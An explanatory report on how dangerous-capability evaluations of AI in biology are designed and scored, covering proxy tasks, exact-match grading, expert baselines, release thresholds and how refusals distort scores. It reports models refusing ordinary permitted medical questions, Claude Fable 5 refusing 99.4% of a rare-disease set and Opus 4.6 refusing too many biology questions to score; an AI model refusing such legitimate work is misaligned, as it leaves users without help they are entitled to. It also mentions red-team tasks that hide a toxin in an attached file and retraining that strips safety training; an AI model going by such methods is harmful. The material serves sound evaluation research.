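# Task selection and reference standards in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI in biology

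## What an evaluation of biological capability measures

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm. AI developers, government institutes and outside specialists run them. In biology, the systems tested are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and research assistants. The tests are mostly sets of questions and tasks, such as finding the faulty step in a laboratory protocol, analysing a protein sequence or deciding whether to help with a request. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard for reporting such tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that several leading developers publish the results alongside new models and cite them to support claims about how risky a model is.

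Biologists have worried about misuse since long before language models existed. They use the term "dual use" for research that could bring both benefit and harm. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. The concern is the small remainder, above all work on pathogens that could start a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the danger from AI as the possibility that a capable assistant might make it easier to create a known biological threat, or even a new one.

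### Capability, refusal and risk

A single test seldom measures more than one of three separate quantities: what a system can do, what it will do, and how much danger results.

A system's capabilities are the tasks it can complete when someone makes a serious effort to get its best work. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing and reasoning about computer code, separates capabilities in this sense from propensities, the behaviours a model may show while it completes a task. Refusing to help is also a behaviour. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a refusal by the model, which its developer has trained to decline harmful requests, from a block by a provider filter, which is software around the model that stops a request or a reply independently of the model's reasoning. Both leave the user without help, but a blocked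 request also leaves the evaluator with no evidence about what the model would have done.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents (systems that use tools to work through a job in many steps) on three biology tasks. The models' willingness to attempt these tasks varied widely, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. The prompt for one task concealed a malicious purpose, and three models refused it on every attempt. On another task, about a liquid-handling robot, only one model ever refused. If the evaluators had scored every refusal as zero, the most cautious models would have looked like the least competent. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a low score may reflect a weak model, a weak effort to draw out its abilities, or safeguards that nobody tried hard to get around. A developer who tests a model only with its safeguards in place can therefore make it look less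 dangerous than it would be if someone got past them.

Risk depends on many factors that a set of questions can't measure. Pannu and colleagues stress that evaluators should ask what a model adds to existing tools such as internet search engines. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. A model could answer every question on a test correctly and still add little if a determined reader could have found the same answers in an afternoon. Wintermute and colleagues list other barriers to harm, including the screening of DNA orders, oversight by research institutions and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. They also expect that causing harm would take many exchanges with a model, with laboratory results in between. The developers' own risk thresholds, which set the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards, are judgements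 about all of these factors, not cutoff scores on a test.

### From task to score

ProtocolQA, part of the public benchmark LAB-Bench, consists of multiple-choice questions based on published laboratory protocols. The question writers alter or remove a step, describe a hypothetical outcome, and ask which change would fix the procedure.

Before writing any prompts, an evaluator chooses the task, in this case troubleshooting, because it seems to be a skill that an attacker would need and might lack. That is an inference from ordinary laboratory work to a threat, and McCaslin and colleagues want developers to make it explicit by specifying the kind of actor, the route to misuse, and the capability.

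Scores also depend on the prompt, the model's settings and tools, and the form of the question. Meta's scores varied somewhat with the general instructions that preceded the questions, and a tool for searching the relevant papers greatly raised accuracy on LAB-Bench's literature questions. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic, so OpenAI's and Meta's ProtocolQA scores come from different tests.

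The output may be an answer, a refusal, a response blocked by a filter, or text that the grading program cannot read. Two of the models in Meta's comparison sometimes formatted their multiple-choice answers badly, so Meta used another language model to extract the intended choice before scoring.

The grader compares the model's output with a reference standard, which is the answer or criteria used to judge whether the output is right. For multiple-choice questions, this means matching a letter. Free-text answers need a human expert or a grading model, and someone must check how well the graders agree.

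Finally, the evaluator decides whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer or is left out of the total, then averages over all items and often over repeated attempts. The published figure usually carries a margin of error. Meta explains that its margins combine the uncertainty from the limited number of questions with that from variation between a model's repeated answers. Such margins do not account for mistakes in the answer key or an unrepresentative choice of questions, so a very precise score can still measure the wrong thing.

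### Kinds of task

The shares of different kinds of task in a test set make up its task mix. Six terms cover most of what evaluators use.

| Kind of task | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary science with no evident route to serious harm | A sequence question about PCR, a standard reaction for copying DNA |
| Dual-use | Work with legitimate research value whose results someone could also misuse | Finding out why a virology experiment failed |
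| Hazardous | A direct request for knowledge or work that leads towards serious harm | McCaslin and colleagues print an invented specimen with the pathogen, the trait and the procedure blacked out |
| Proxy | A safe task that stands in for a hazardous one because it draws on the same skills | A protocol question about a low-risk organism that resembles a dangerous one, as in Meta's tests |
| Routine | A task adapted from legitimate published research, which may contain alarming words | Designing small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom (Wintermute and colleagues) |
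| Red-team | A task that evaluators write to contain a hazard, to see whether the system notices or helps | A plainly worded request for help in producing a protein, where only the attached sequence file reveals a toxin (Wintermute and colleagues) |

The labels benign, dual-use and hazardous describe a task's content, while proxy, routine and red-team describe its origin and its role in the test, so a task can have one label from each group. The cobra-toxin task, for example, is both routine and dual-use. A proxy task may be benign, and it is useful only if a model that does well on the harmless organism would do about as well on the dangerous one.

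Evaluators accept that extra inference partly because hazardous test items are hard to handle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that publishing details of a test could itself draw attention to ways of misusing AI. Wintermute and colleagues have released two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the full set, so outsiders cannot check most of them. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive material to an independent body and publish that body's statement about it.

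### Four standards of correctness

An answer key lists the answer, or set of answers, counted as correct for each question. Grading against the key takes little effort and gives the same result for the same response every time, even if the key is wrong.

An expert hazard label records a judgement that a system should answer a task or refuse it. In one part of their study, Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge tasks instead of performing them. A model passed a red-team task if it refused and named at least one of the risks that a human reviewer had assigned to the task. It passed a routine task if it accepted and raised no flag. The researchers say, however, that a biosecurity refusal test has no single correct answer, and that an ideal system might refuse some of their routine tasks. Developers may reasonably differ on which tasks a system should refuse. Over-refusal, which means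 refusing a task labelled as one to answer, is therefore an error relative to a particular policy, and a weaker sort of error than getting a DNA sequence wrong.

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions. It provides a comparison for a model's total score but cannot establish whether any one answer is right. Human specialists spent 175 person-hours on the three tasks in *ABC-Bench*, with nine to thirteen people on each. Their mean scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20, and every model tested outperformed the median human. However, the specialists were a small group who found the tasks very hard, and some of their errors were in programming rather than biology. A claim that a model beat human performance is hard to interpret without such details.

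A physical outcome is the result of laboratory work. Researchers give one group of people access to an AI system and another group only the usual resources, then compare what the two groups achieve. This comparison comes closest to measuring uplift, because a fluent answer that leads to a failed experiment is not counted as a success.

### The Frontier Model Forum's division

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) sorts biological tests by domain and by method. It lists three methods. Benchmark evaluations are repeatable sets of questions or tasks, usually with automated grading. In red-team exercises, human experts test a system live and adversarially, often acting as attackers, and change their approach as it responds. (The red-team tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are fixed written items, so they count as benchmarks under this taxonomy.)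 Controlled studies compare people with and without access to AI, either at a computer or in a laboratory, and typically assign participants to groups at random.

The four domains run from general science towards independent action:

- scientific knowledge, meaning biological facts and concepts;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph;
- hazardous biological knowledge, which the Forum divides into steps from the first idea for a weapon to the amplification of an attack's effects;
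- automated processes, where the question is whether a system can carry out steps by itself.

The Forum adds safeguard evaluations, which apply across these domains and measure what capabilities remain available after a developer has added protections. Evaluators run many of the other tests earlier, after the developer has trained the model but before it adds mitigations. Whether a score reflects capability alone or also the effect of refusals therefore depends partly on when the model was tested. Readers cannot tell which it reflects unless they know which version of the model the evaluators used.

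### The comparison with medical tests

Medical researchers have long worked with measurements that depend on which cases they choose and on an imperfect standard for the correct answer. To study a diagnostic test, they give it to a group of people and compare the results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Both vary with the group of people tested, even when the test itself stays the same.

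*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a common problem called spectrum bias. Researchers who recruit patients and healthy controls separately tend to get "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". These groups are easy to tell apart, so sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. A review of 184 studies found that such designs overestimated performance about threefold, as measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, rather than by plain accuracy. Not every difference between groups is equally misleading. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) reserve the word "bias" for differences that affect sensitivity or specificity and also change what a result implies about a patient's chance of disease. In their data on 1,781 women who had a cervical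 smear, age, study setting and papillomavirus test result all affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity.

Refusal tests are a close parallel. If a refusal counts as a positive result, sensitivity is the share of hazardous tasks that a system refuses, and specificity is the share of legitimate tasks that it answers. Almost any system would score well on a test that mixed crude requests for weapons with questions about houseplants. Wintermute and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, using legitimate ones that often contain alarming words and hazardous ones that avoid them. Their figures could therefore be quite different from those for an ordinary day's requests. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which tests AI models on 50 hard radiology cases, acknowledges a spectrum bias of this kind.

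Errors in the reference standard can matter as much. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared people's readings of medical images first with the original labels and then with an independent radiologist standard. Without AI help, the same readings were 60.4% accurate against the original labels and 78.4% accurate against the new standard. This 18-point difference combines the effects of better labels and an easier set of cases, because the researchers also dropped ambiguous images, and it does not show how much each contributed. Of the 27 remaining images, 21 were in one class and 6 in the other, so always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.8%. The average of the accuracies on the two classes, which that imbalance does not inflate, still rose from 60.4% to 76.4%, but the second figure also excludes the ambiguous images.

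A faulty standard can make a system look better as well as worse. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) treats apparent performance under imperfect labels as a range. Apparent performance is highest when the model's mistakes coincide with mistakes in the labels and are marked correct, and lowest when the two sets of mistakes overlap as little as possible, because both then count against the model.

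Reviewers of medical studies look for such faults with a checklist, *QUADAS-2* (2011), which has four domains: patient selection, the index test (the test under study), the reference standard, and flow and timing. Each domain has signalling questions, such as whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (2026), Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues adapted the checklist to language models by replacing patients with questions. On item selection, they ask whether the questions came from official examinations or validated banks, and whether selection after the fact could have inflated accuracy. On test procedure, they ask whether the researchers fixed prompts, settings and model versions in advance. On the reference standard, they ask whether someone determined the right answers independently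 of the model's output and settled disputes by a documented process. Their fourth domain includes whether all items entered the analysis, and the handling of refusals would belong there.

In 21 of the 39 studies in that review, the researchers had written the questions themselves. Reported accuracy for ChatGPT-4 ranged from 25.6% on 30 questions about prosthodontics to 93.8% on 16 questions about general dentistry. Scoring rules and test dates also differed, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole gap, but neither figure measures the model's accuracy in dentistry as a whole. Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, made a similar adaptation and rated the risk of bias as high where a study used simplified cases or did not report its cases.

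Reviewers using the checklist's successor, *Quadas-3* (2026), first describe an ideal trial and then judge each accuracy estimate separately, instead of judging the study as a whole as they did with the older version. Judging estimates separately should suit AI evaluations, since one model report may contain a dozen scores of very uneven quality. The ideal trial is harder to adapt. In medicine, it has a single consecutive group of patients who all receive both the test and the reference standard. Evaluators have no comparable series of requests from would-be attackers to sample, so they have to decide for themselves what such requests would look like.

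## Benign, dual-use and proxy tasks in Meta's Code World Model report

Before Meta released Code World Model (CWM) with open weights, which anyone can download and run, it chose three groups of biology tests for the model: public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests that it calls high-risk because they cover work on harmful agents or on proxies for them. It gave the same tests to three open-weight models that were already available: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. The report is dated May 2026, but its web references were accessed in September 2025 and the comparison models all date from 2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation of open models.

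The public group included LAB-Bench, BioLP-Bench and WMDP-Bio. LAB-Bench tests benign biology. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistake that would ruin an experiment while ignoring harmless changes to the protocol. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a multiple-choice test of dual-use knowledge about pathogens and biotechnology.

Three of the private tests came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory techniques. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting virology experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer open-weight model. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority.

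SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists MBCT and HPCT as non-public. Keeping a benchmark private protects the validity of its scores as well as its content. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift for people without biology training, and a few participants came across LAB-Bench questions posted in full online. The same questions could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

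### How experts chose the proxy organisms

Meta built two proxy sets with the consultancy Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, the experts started from biological agents of concern and listed the laboratory workflows an attacker would have to complete, from obtaining an agent to producing and storing it. They then mapped those workflows onto proxy agents, which have similar properties but less potential for harm. The questions cover failed experiments and tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from laboratory work. The set has 200 questions with one correct answer and another 100 with several.

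For the BioProtocol Proxy, the team picked 15 proxy organisms, and experts wrote detailed protocols for obtaining and growing each. Variants for other methods and local conditions brought the total to 60 protocols. The 400 single-answer questions based on the protocols cover predicting and correcting sequences and spotting missing steps.

The test has nearly seven questions per protocol, so a model that misunderstands one protocol may miss several questions at once. These 400 questions therefore carry less information than 400 unrelated ones would. Meta calculates its margins of error by resampling individual questions, which ignores the grouping. If answers on the same protocol had a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed figure), gpt-oss-120b's margin of ±4.8 points would grow to about ±6.

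A proxy task tests the same technique on a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one. It is a good substitute if the technique is the hard part of the work. If the hard part is some peculiarity of the dangerous agent, the proxy questions omit it, and a high score is poor evidence that a model could handle it. Differences in how much has been published on each organism could also distort the score. A harmless laboratory organism may have a larger literature than its dangerous relative, which would make the proxy questions easier for a model trained on that literature. But some dangerous pathogens are among the most studied organisms in medicine, so a proxy could also be harder than the task it replaces.

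Meta did not run a matched set of questions on the dangerous organisms themselves. The closest comparison is HPCT, which concerns real pathogens and uses the same several-answer format as the second part of the BioKnowledge Proxy. gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1% on HPCT and 42.2% on the proxy questions. For each of the other three models, the two scores were within 2.5 points of each other. These results show no sign that the models did much worse on real pathogens, but the evidence is weak because the tests used different questions and each score has a margin of error of about eight points. Physical trials would be needed to test whether written answers of either kind predict success in the laboratory.

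Refusals didn't follow the true hazard either. gpt-oss-120b refused 3.75% of the single-answer BioKnowledge questions, which concern the safer organisms, and none of the HPCT questions. (Meta's discussion of limitations also mentions refusals on the BioProtocol set, though its table of refusal rates shows none.)

### One model, scores from 25% to 86%

The table gives accuracy in per cent, sorted by the score of gpt-oss-120b, which came first on six of the eight rows.

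| Test | Group | Questions | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Public | 1,273, one answer | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy | High-risk | 200, one answer | 76.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| BioProtocol Proxy | High-risk | 400, one answer | 50.3 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| HPCT | High-risk | 100, several answers | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 31.2 |
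| MBCT | Dual-use | 200, several answers | 47.4 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 32.7 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy | High-risk | 100, several answers | 42.2 | 40.7 | 35.2 | 28.7 |
| VCT (text only) | Dual-use | 101, several answers | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| BioLP-Bench | Public | Open-ended | 25.0 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 |

Scores in the report track the answer format much more closely than the danger of the subject. All four models score higher on every single-answer test than on any several-answer test, and lowest on the one open-ended test. Scores don't fall as the subject becomes more dangerous, even though hazardous know-how is supposed to be rare. The highest and lowest scores are both on public tests, with the high-risk tests scattered between them. There are only eight tests, and their questions surely differ in difficulty too, but comparing a "dual-use score" with a "high-risk score" from this report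 also means comparing formats.

### Pooling the tests

Suppose someone wants one figure for a model's knowledge of biology. A common method is to put all the questions in one pile and count the share answered correctly. If the tests have n₁, n₂, … questions and the model's accuracy on them is a₁, a₂, …, then:

pooled score = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

For gpt-oss-120b on WMDP-Bio and VCT, pooling the questions gives (1,273 × 86.3 + 101 × 40.7) ÷ 1,374, or 82.9%. The plain mean of the two scores is 63.5%, and the 19-point gap comes entirely from the weights. WMDP-Bio supplies 93% of the pooled questions and VCT supplies 7%, although Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates VCT as substantially more informative.

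If w is the weight on WMDP-Bio, the combined score is 40.7 + 45.6w, so shifting ten percentage points of weight from one test to the other changes the score by 4.6 points. Depending on the weight chosen, an evaluator could report any score from 41% to 86% for the same answers.

Pooling also shrinks differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick matched gpt-oss-120b on WMDP-Bio and scored 13 points lower on VCT. Their pooled scores, 82.1% and 82.9%, differ by less than a point, while their plain means differ by nearly seven. The pooled score looks more trustworthy because it draws on more questions, but it is mostly a WMDP-Bio score. If the errors on the two tests are independent, gpt-oss-120b's margin of error is about ±1.9 points for the pooled score and ±4.3 for the plain mean.

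Meta reports each test separately, which avoids the problem of combining the scores. Over the seven rows with a stated number of questions, gpt-oss-120b would score 70.7% if the questions were pooled and 55.9% if the tests were weighted equally. Both figures are hard to defend as measures of danger. Pooling gives more weight to tests with more questions, but the number of questions partly reflects how easy they were to write, which is unrelated to how badly an attacker needs the skill. Equal weights are also arbitrary, since splitting a test in two changes them. More fundamentally, any average lets strength on one test make up for weakness on another, whereas a person who needs both textbook knowledge and troubleshooting can't substitute one for the other. The lower score is probably more informative about how such a person would fare.

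### Does guessing explain the format gap?

On the BioKnowledge Proxy, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% when one answer was right and 42.2% when several were. Blind guessing helps more in the first format, so part of this gap of 34 points could be luck. The standard correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If a is the raw accuracy and g the chance that a guess succeeds, then:

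corrected score = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Meta doesn't state the number of options per question, so correcting the scores for guessing requires an assumption. If the single-answer questions have four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time and the corrected score is 68.7%. If the multiple-answer questions have four statements, any number of which may be true, a random guess gets the whole set right one time in 16 and the corrected score is 38.3%. Under these assumptions, the gap between the two scores falls from 34 points to about 30.

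The exact number of options matters little, because blind guesses on the single-answer questions would have to succeed about 59% of the time to account for the whole gap, and even two-option questions give only 50%. If the model had enough partial knowledge to always narrow the options to two before guessing, its corrected score would be 53%, still well above 42.2%.

The scoring rule better explains the low scores. In the several-answer format, SecureBio requires a model to select all the correct answers, and Reflection AI states that SecureBio's tests give credit only when the selected set matches the reference set exactly. MBCT and VCT questions have four to ten statements each. Suppose Meta's questions are similar and a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its probability of getting a question with k statements right is then p to the power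 k. Under these assumptions, gpt-oss-120b's 42.2% corresponds to judging 81% of statements correctly if there are four per question, or 92% if there are ten. Real judgements within a question are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can judge most statements correctly and still fail most of the questions.

The same rule widens the gap between models. gpt-oss-120b was seven points ahead of CWM on the single-answer questions and 13.5 points ahead on the several-answer questions. With four statements per question, CWM's 28.7% corresponds to judging 73% of statements correctly, so a difference of seven or eight points per statement is enough to produce the 13.5-point gap. The sets of 200 and 100 questions may also differ in difficulty, which could explain some of the difference.

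Zhang and colleagues supplemented exact-match scores with edit distance, which counts the selections someone would have to add or remove to reach the right set. This distinguishes a near miss from an answer that is completely wrong. Exact match still has merit if the concern is a procedure in which one wrong step ruins the result.

### What "above expert" means

Meta reports that human experts scored 22% on VCT, 31% on HPCT and 33% on MBCT. On these tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 19, 17 and 14 percentage points higher than the experts, respectively, while CWM scored about the same as the experts.

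Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at SecureBio, report that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On MBCT and HPCT, each expert answered only a subset of questions that matched their specialism, and the reference figure comes from the median expert. The models answered every question, so the human and model scores come from different mixes of questions. This probably favours the experts, since they didn't have to answer questions about unfamiliar fields.

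Meta's comparisons between CWM and human experts are less precise than they look. Meta prints a margin of ±0.0 beside each human score, which can't be the real uncertainty for a group of people answering different subsets. It treats 33% on MBCT as the experts' median, whereas Reflection AI cites SecureBio as saying that 33% exceeds the median. For VCT, Reflection gives 21.1% on the text-only questions, while Meta gives 22%. Small changes in method can also determine whether a model scores above or below the experts. CWM's HPCT score ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% as Meta varied the general instructions, and the expert score was 31%.

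The virologists' score of 22% is low mostly because of the exact-match rule, not because they know little virology. By the same calculation as before, an expert who judges about 69% of statements correctly would get 22% of four-statement questions right. With ten statements per question, the expert would have to judge 86% of them correctly to get the same score.

How Meta's models compare with human experts depends on the benchmark. On LAB-Bench's benign tasks, all four models scored below experts, except on literature questions where they had a search tool. On WMDP-Bio, all four scored above the only expert figure mentioned in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), which is about 60% on a subset of the questions.

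"Above expert" on VCT means that a model selects exactly the right set of statements more often than a specialist working alone for up to half an hour with the internet. It doesn't mean that the model could run the specialist's laboratory, or that someone using it would perform at the specialist's level. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on the second point. Ten novices answered questions from the three SecureBio tests, sometimes with access to several models and sometimes with only the internet. With the models, their accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on HPCT, above the experts on both. On MBCT, however, the novices with models scored 25.3%, below both the experts (32.5%) and the best model working alone (49.2%), so they had access to better answers than they gave. The novices also had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts,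 which somewhat favored them in the two comparisons they won.

### Rankings change with the test

Of the four models Meta compared, Qwen3-Coder came first on the BioProtocol Proxy and last on BioLP-Bench, although both concern laboratory protocols. CWM was last on seven of the eight rows in the table but second on BioLP-Bench. Some of these changes in rank are noise. Qwen3-Coder led on the BioProtocol Proxy by 0.7 points, with a margin of error of almost five. On BioLP-Bench it trailed CWM by 5.2 points, which is more than the two margins of error can easily explain. BioLP-Bench requires a free-text diagnosis, which another model grades, while the BioProtocol Proxy is multiple-choice.

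The ranking of the most capable models also changes from test to test. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares two versions of Muse Spark with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored highest on HPCT, with 64.3%, but lowest on VCT and MBCT. The standard Muse Spark scored highest on MBCT but lowest on HPCT and WMDP-Bio. Claude Opus 4.6 has no score on any of these tests because it refused too many questions.

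It is uncertain how closely a second run would reproduce these results. When Meta retested Llama 4 Maverick for the April report, its HPCT score rose from 39.4% to 44.9%, while its MBCT score barely changed. The model was the same, and the 5.5-point rise is within the published margin, but it is larger than the gap between any two adjacent models in the HPCT ranking of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and the two Muse Sparks.

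Reflection AI ran the three SecureBio tests three times each on its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models. Beam came eighth on MBCT with 48.5%, joint third on VCT with 52% and first on HPCT with 61%. Its first place on HPCT means little, because five models were within one percentage point of each other and the test has 100 questions. The difference between eighth on routine molecular biology (MBCT) and joint third on virology (VCT) is more substantial, because the leading model on MBCT was almost 11 points ahead of Beam. Reflection counts refusals, and any other answer that isn't an exact match, as wrong.

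Beam's 52% on VCT and the 40.7% that gpt-oss-120b scored in Meta's tests come from different sets of questions, so the difference isn't necessarily progress. Of the 279 questions in VCT's July 2026 version, 172 need images, and Reflection ran the other 107. Meta's text-only set had 101. If the newer set were the older one plus six questions, Beam's score on the original 101 would be between 49% and 55%, depending on how it did on the additions, and the comparison would be valid. But a new version may also contain rewritten questions or corrected answers, and their effect on the score can't be bounded this way.

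### No worse than what is already available

Meta released CWM because it performed at or below the level of comparable open models and so, in Meta's judgement, added no risk beyond what was already available. This relative rule makes sense in terms of uplift, since someone who can already download gpt-oss-120b gains little biological help from a weaker model. The rule can also work with imperfect tests, since a flawed question or a strict scoring method affects all the models, though not always equally. And the developer doesn't have to decide what VCT score would be dangerous, which nobody knows how to do with confidence.

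The result depends on the comparison group. On BioLP-Bench, CWM scored higher than two of the three other models and passed only because gpt-oss-120b did better. CWM's lead over the next-highest model was smaller than the margin of error. Meta also compared the models only as their developers released them, not after retraining to remove safety training or improve a harmful skill. Anyone with the weights can attempt such retraining, and two models with equal scores might respond very differently to it.

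A more serious objection is that the standard rises with every release. The best HPCT score was 48.1% in Meta's comparison and 60.7% in Reflection's, excluding Beam. A model that scored 55% would have exceeded every open model in Meta's comparison but looked unremarkable in Reflection's. Each developer can truthfully report that its model resembles the others while the whole group becomes more capable. Under the relative rule, even an early release that was a mistake becomes a precedent for later ones.

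In its April report, Meta assessed Muse Spark against an absolute threshold, which was whether deploying the model could substantially contribute to any of several catastrophic scenarios, regardless of what other models could do. Meta could not rule this out, so it rated the model high-risk before safeguards and made release conditional on measures such as refusals and user monitoring. Muse Spark scored 54.4% on MBCT, 49.7% on VCT and 55.7% on HPCT. Beam scored lower on MBCT and higher on the other two, and Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

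The labels overstate the contrast between Meta and Reflection, because Meta removed refusals before scoring, the VCT versions may differ, and both developers drew on other evidence, including tests of AI agents. But much of the disagreement comes from how they judged the scores. Meta used an absolute standard, under which scores well above the expert figures counted towards a high rating, while Reflection used a relative standard, under which similar scores were ordinary. The choice of standard matters more for open-weight models, since a developer can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers and can't withdraw it after release.

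Meta's absolute threshold describes contributing to a scenario but sets no score, and the phrase "cannot rule out" leaves a great deal to judgement. An absolute threshold can also block a release that would change nothing because equally capable models are already available. This is a reason for developers to ask both how a model compares with what people can already get and whether what they can already get is acceptable, which they could do without new tests.

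Reflection AI also applied the relative approach to human participants. It gave ten novices access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and asked all 20 to plan a hazardous virology project on paper. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and a single Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, and the many zeros give that some support. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure the uplift from either.

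## Refusals counted as wrong answers: Claude Fable 5 on medical question sets

Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its comparison because the model refused too many questions. Evaluators who include such a model must decide how to score a refusal, and that decision can change the result more than any difference in the models' knowledge. Some of the clearest measurements of this effect come from medicine, where hardly any of the questions are dangerous.

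Claude Fable 5 is a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters on biology and cybersecurity. That July, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight question sets. MedQA resembles the US medical licensing exam, PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, MedXpertQA Text is at the level of specialist board exams, and RareBench is about diagnosing rare diseases. The other four use medical images.

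The researchers sent each question once through the API, with no worked examples and no extended reasoning. A program checked every reply against a fixed answer key. It recorded a refusal if the API reported one or if the reply matched one of a list of set phrases.

### Two ways to score a refusal

Suppose a test has N questions, of which a model refuses R and answers C correctly. Then:

raw accuracy = C ÷ N

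answered-only accuracy = C ÷ (N − R)

If a model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions and answers 600 correctly, its raw accuracy is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%, and its answered-only accuracy is 600 ÷ 700, or 85.7%. Raw accuracy is the share of questions for which users get a correct answer if they accept every refusal. Answered-only accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct.

Neither figure necessarily equals the score the model would have achieved by attempting every question. That score lies between C ÷ N, if the model would have answered every refused question incorrectly, and (C + R) ÷ N, if it would have answered them all correctly. In the example, the range is 60% to 90%. Its width always equals the refusal rate, so a larger test doesn't narrow it.

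The table shows Fable 5's results as percentages. The raw scores for PathVQA and MedXpertQA MM, the answered-only score for RareBench and all the ranges were calculated from the paper's counts.

| Test | Questions | Refused | Raw | Answered-only | Possible range | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | 1,122 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 66.7 (4 of 6) | 0–100 | 27.7 (GPT-5) |
| PathVQA (tissue slides) | 171 | 41.5 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 17–58 | 21.6 (Opus 4.8) |
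| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 65–85 | 76.6 (Opus 4.6) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 80–97 | 96.0 (GPT-5) |
| MedXpertQA Text | 2,450 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 58–70 | 54.6 (GPT-5) |
| MedXpertQA MM (images) | 400 | 8.0 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 74–82 | 67.2 (GPT-5) |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 250 | 0 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49 | 47.0 (Opus 4.8) |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 179 | 0 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46 | 41.9 (Opus 4.8) |

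The other models refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text sets. On the remaining sets, the main exception was Opus 4.8, which refused 7% of SLAKE questions.

On MedQA and PubMedQA, Fable 5 moves from last place to first when the refused questions are left out. The figures in Okonkwo and colleagues' paper don't support their claim that the same reversal occurs on every set with a substantial refusal rate. Fable 5 already led on both MedXpertQA sets with its refusals counted as errors, and on PathVQA it rises from second to first. Still, a reader who saw only the raw MedQA and PubMedQA scores would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's newest model knew less medicine than its predecessors.

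### Whether the refused questions were harder

Answered-only accuracy equals the true figure only if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. If r is the refusal rate and q is the share of refused questions that the model would have got right, then:

true figure = raw accuracy + r × q

In the worked example, r is 30%. If the refused questions were so hard that the model could only guess among four options, q would be 25% and the true accuracy would be 67.5%, far below the 85.7% on answered questions alone. If the refused questions were all easy, q would be 100% and the true accuracy would be 90%.

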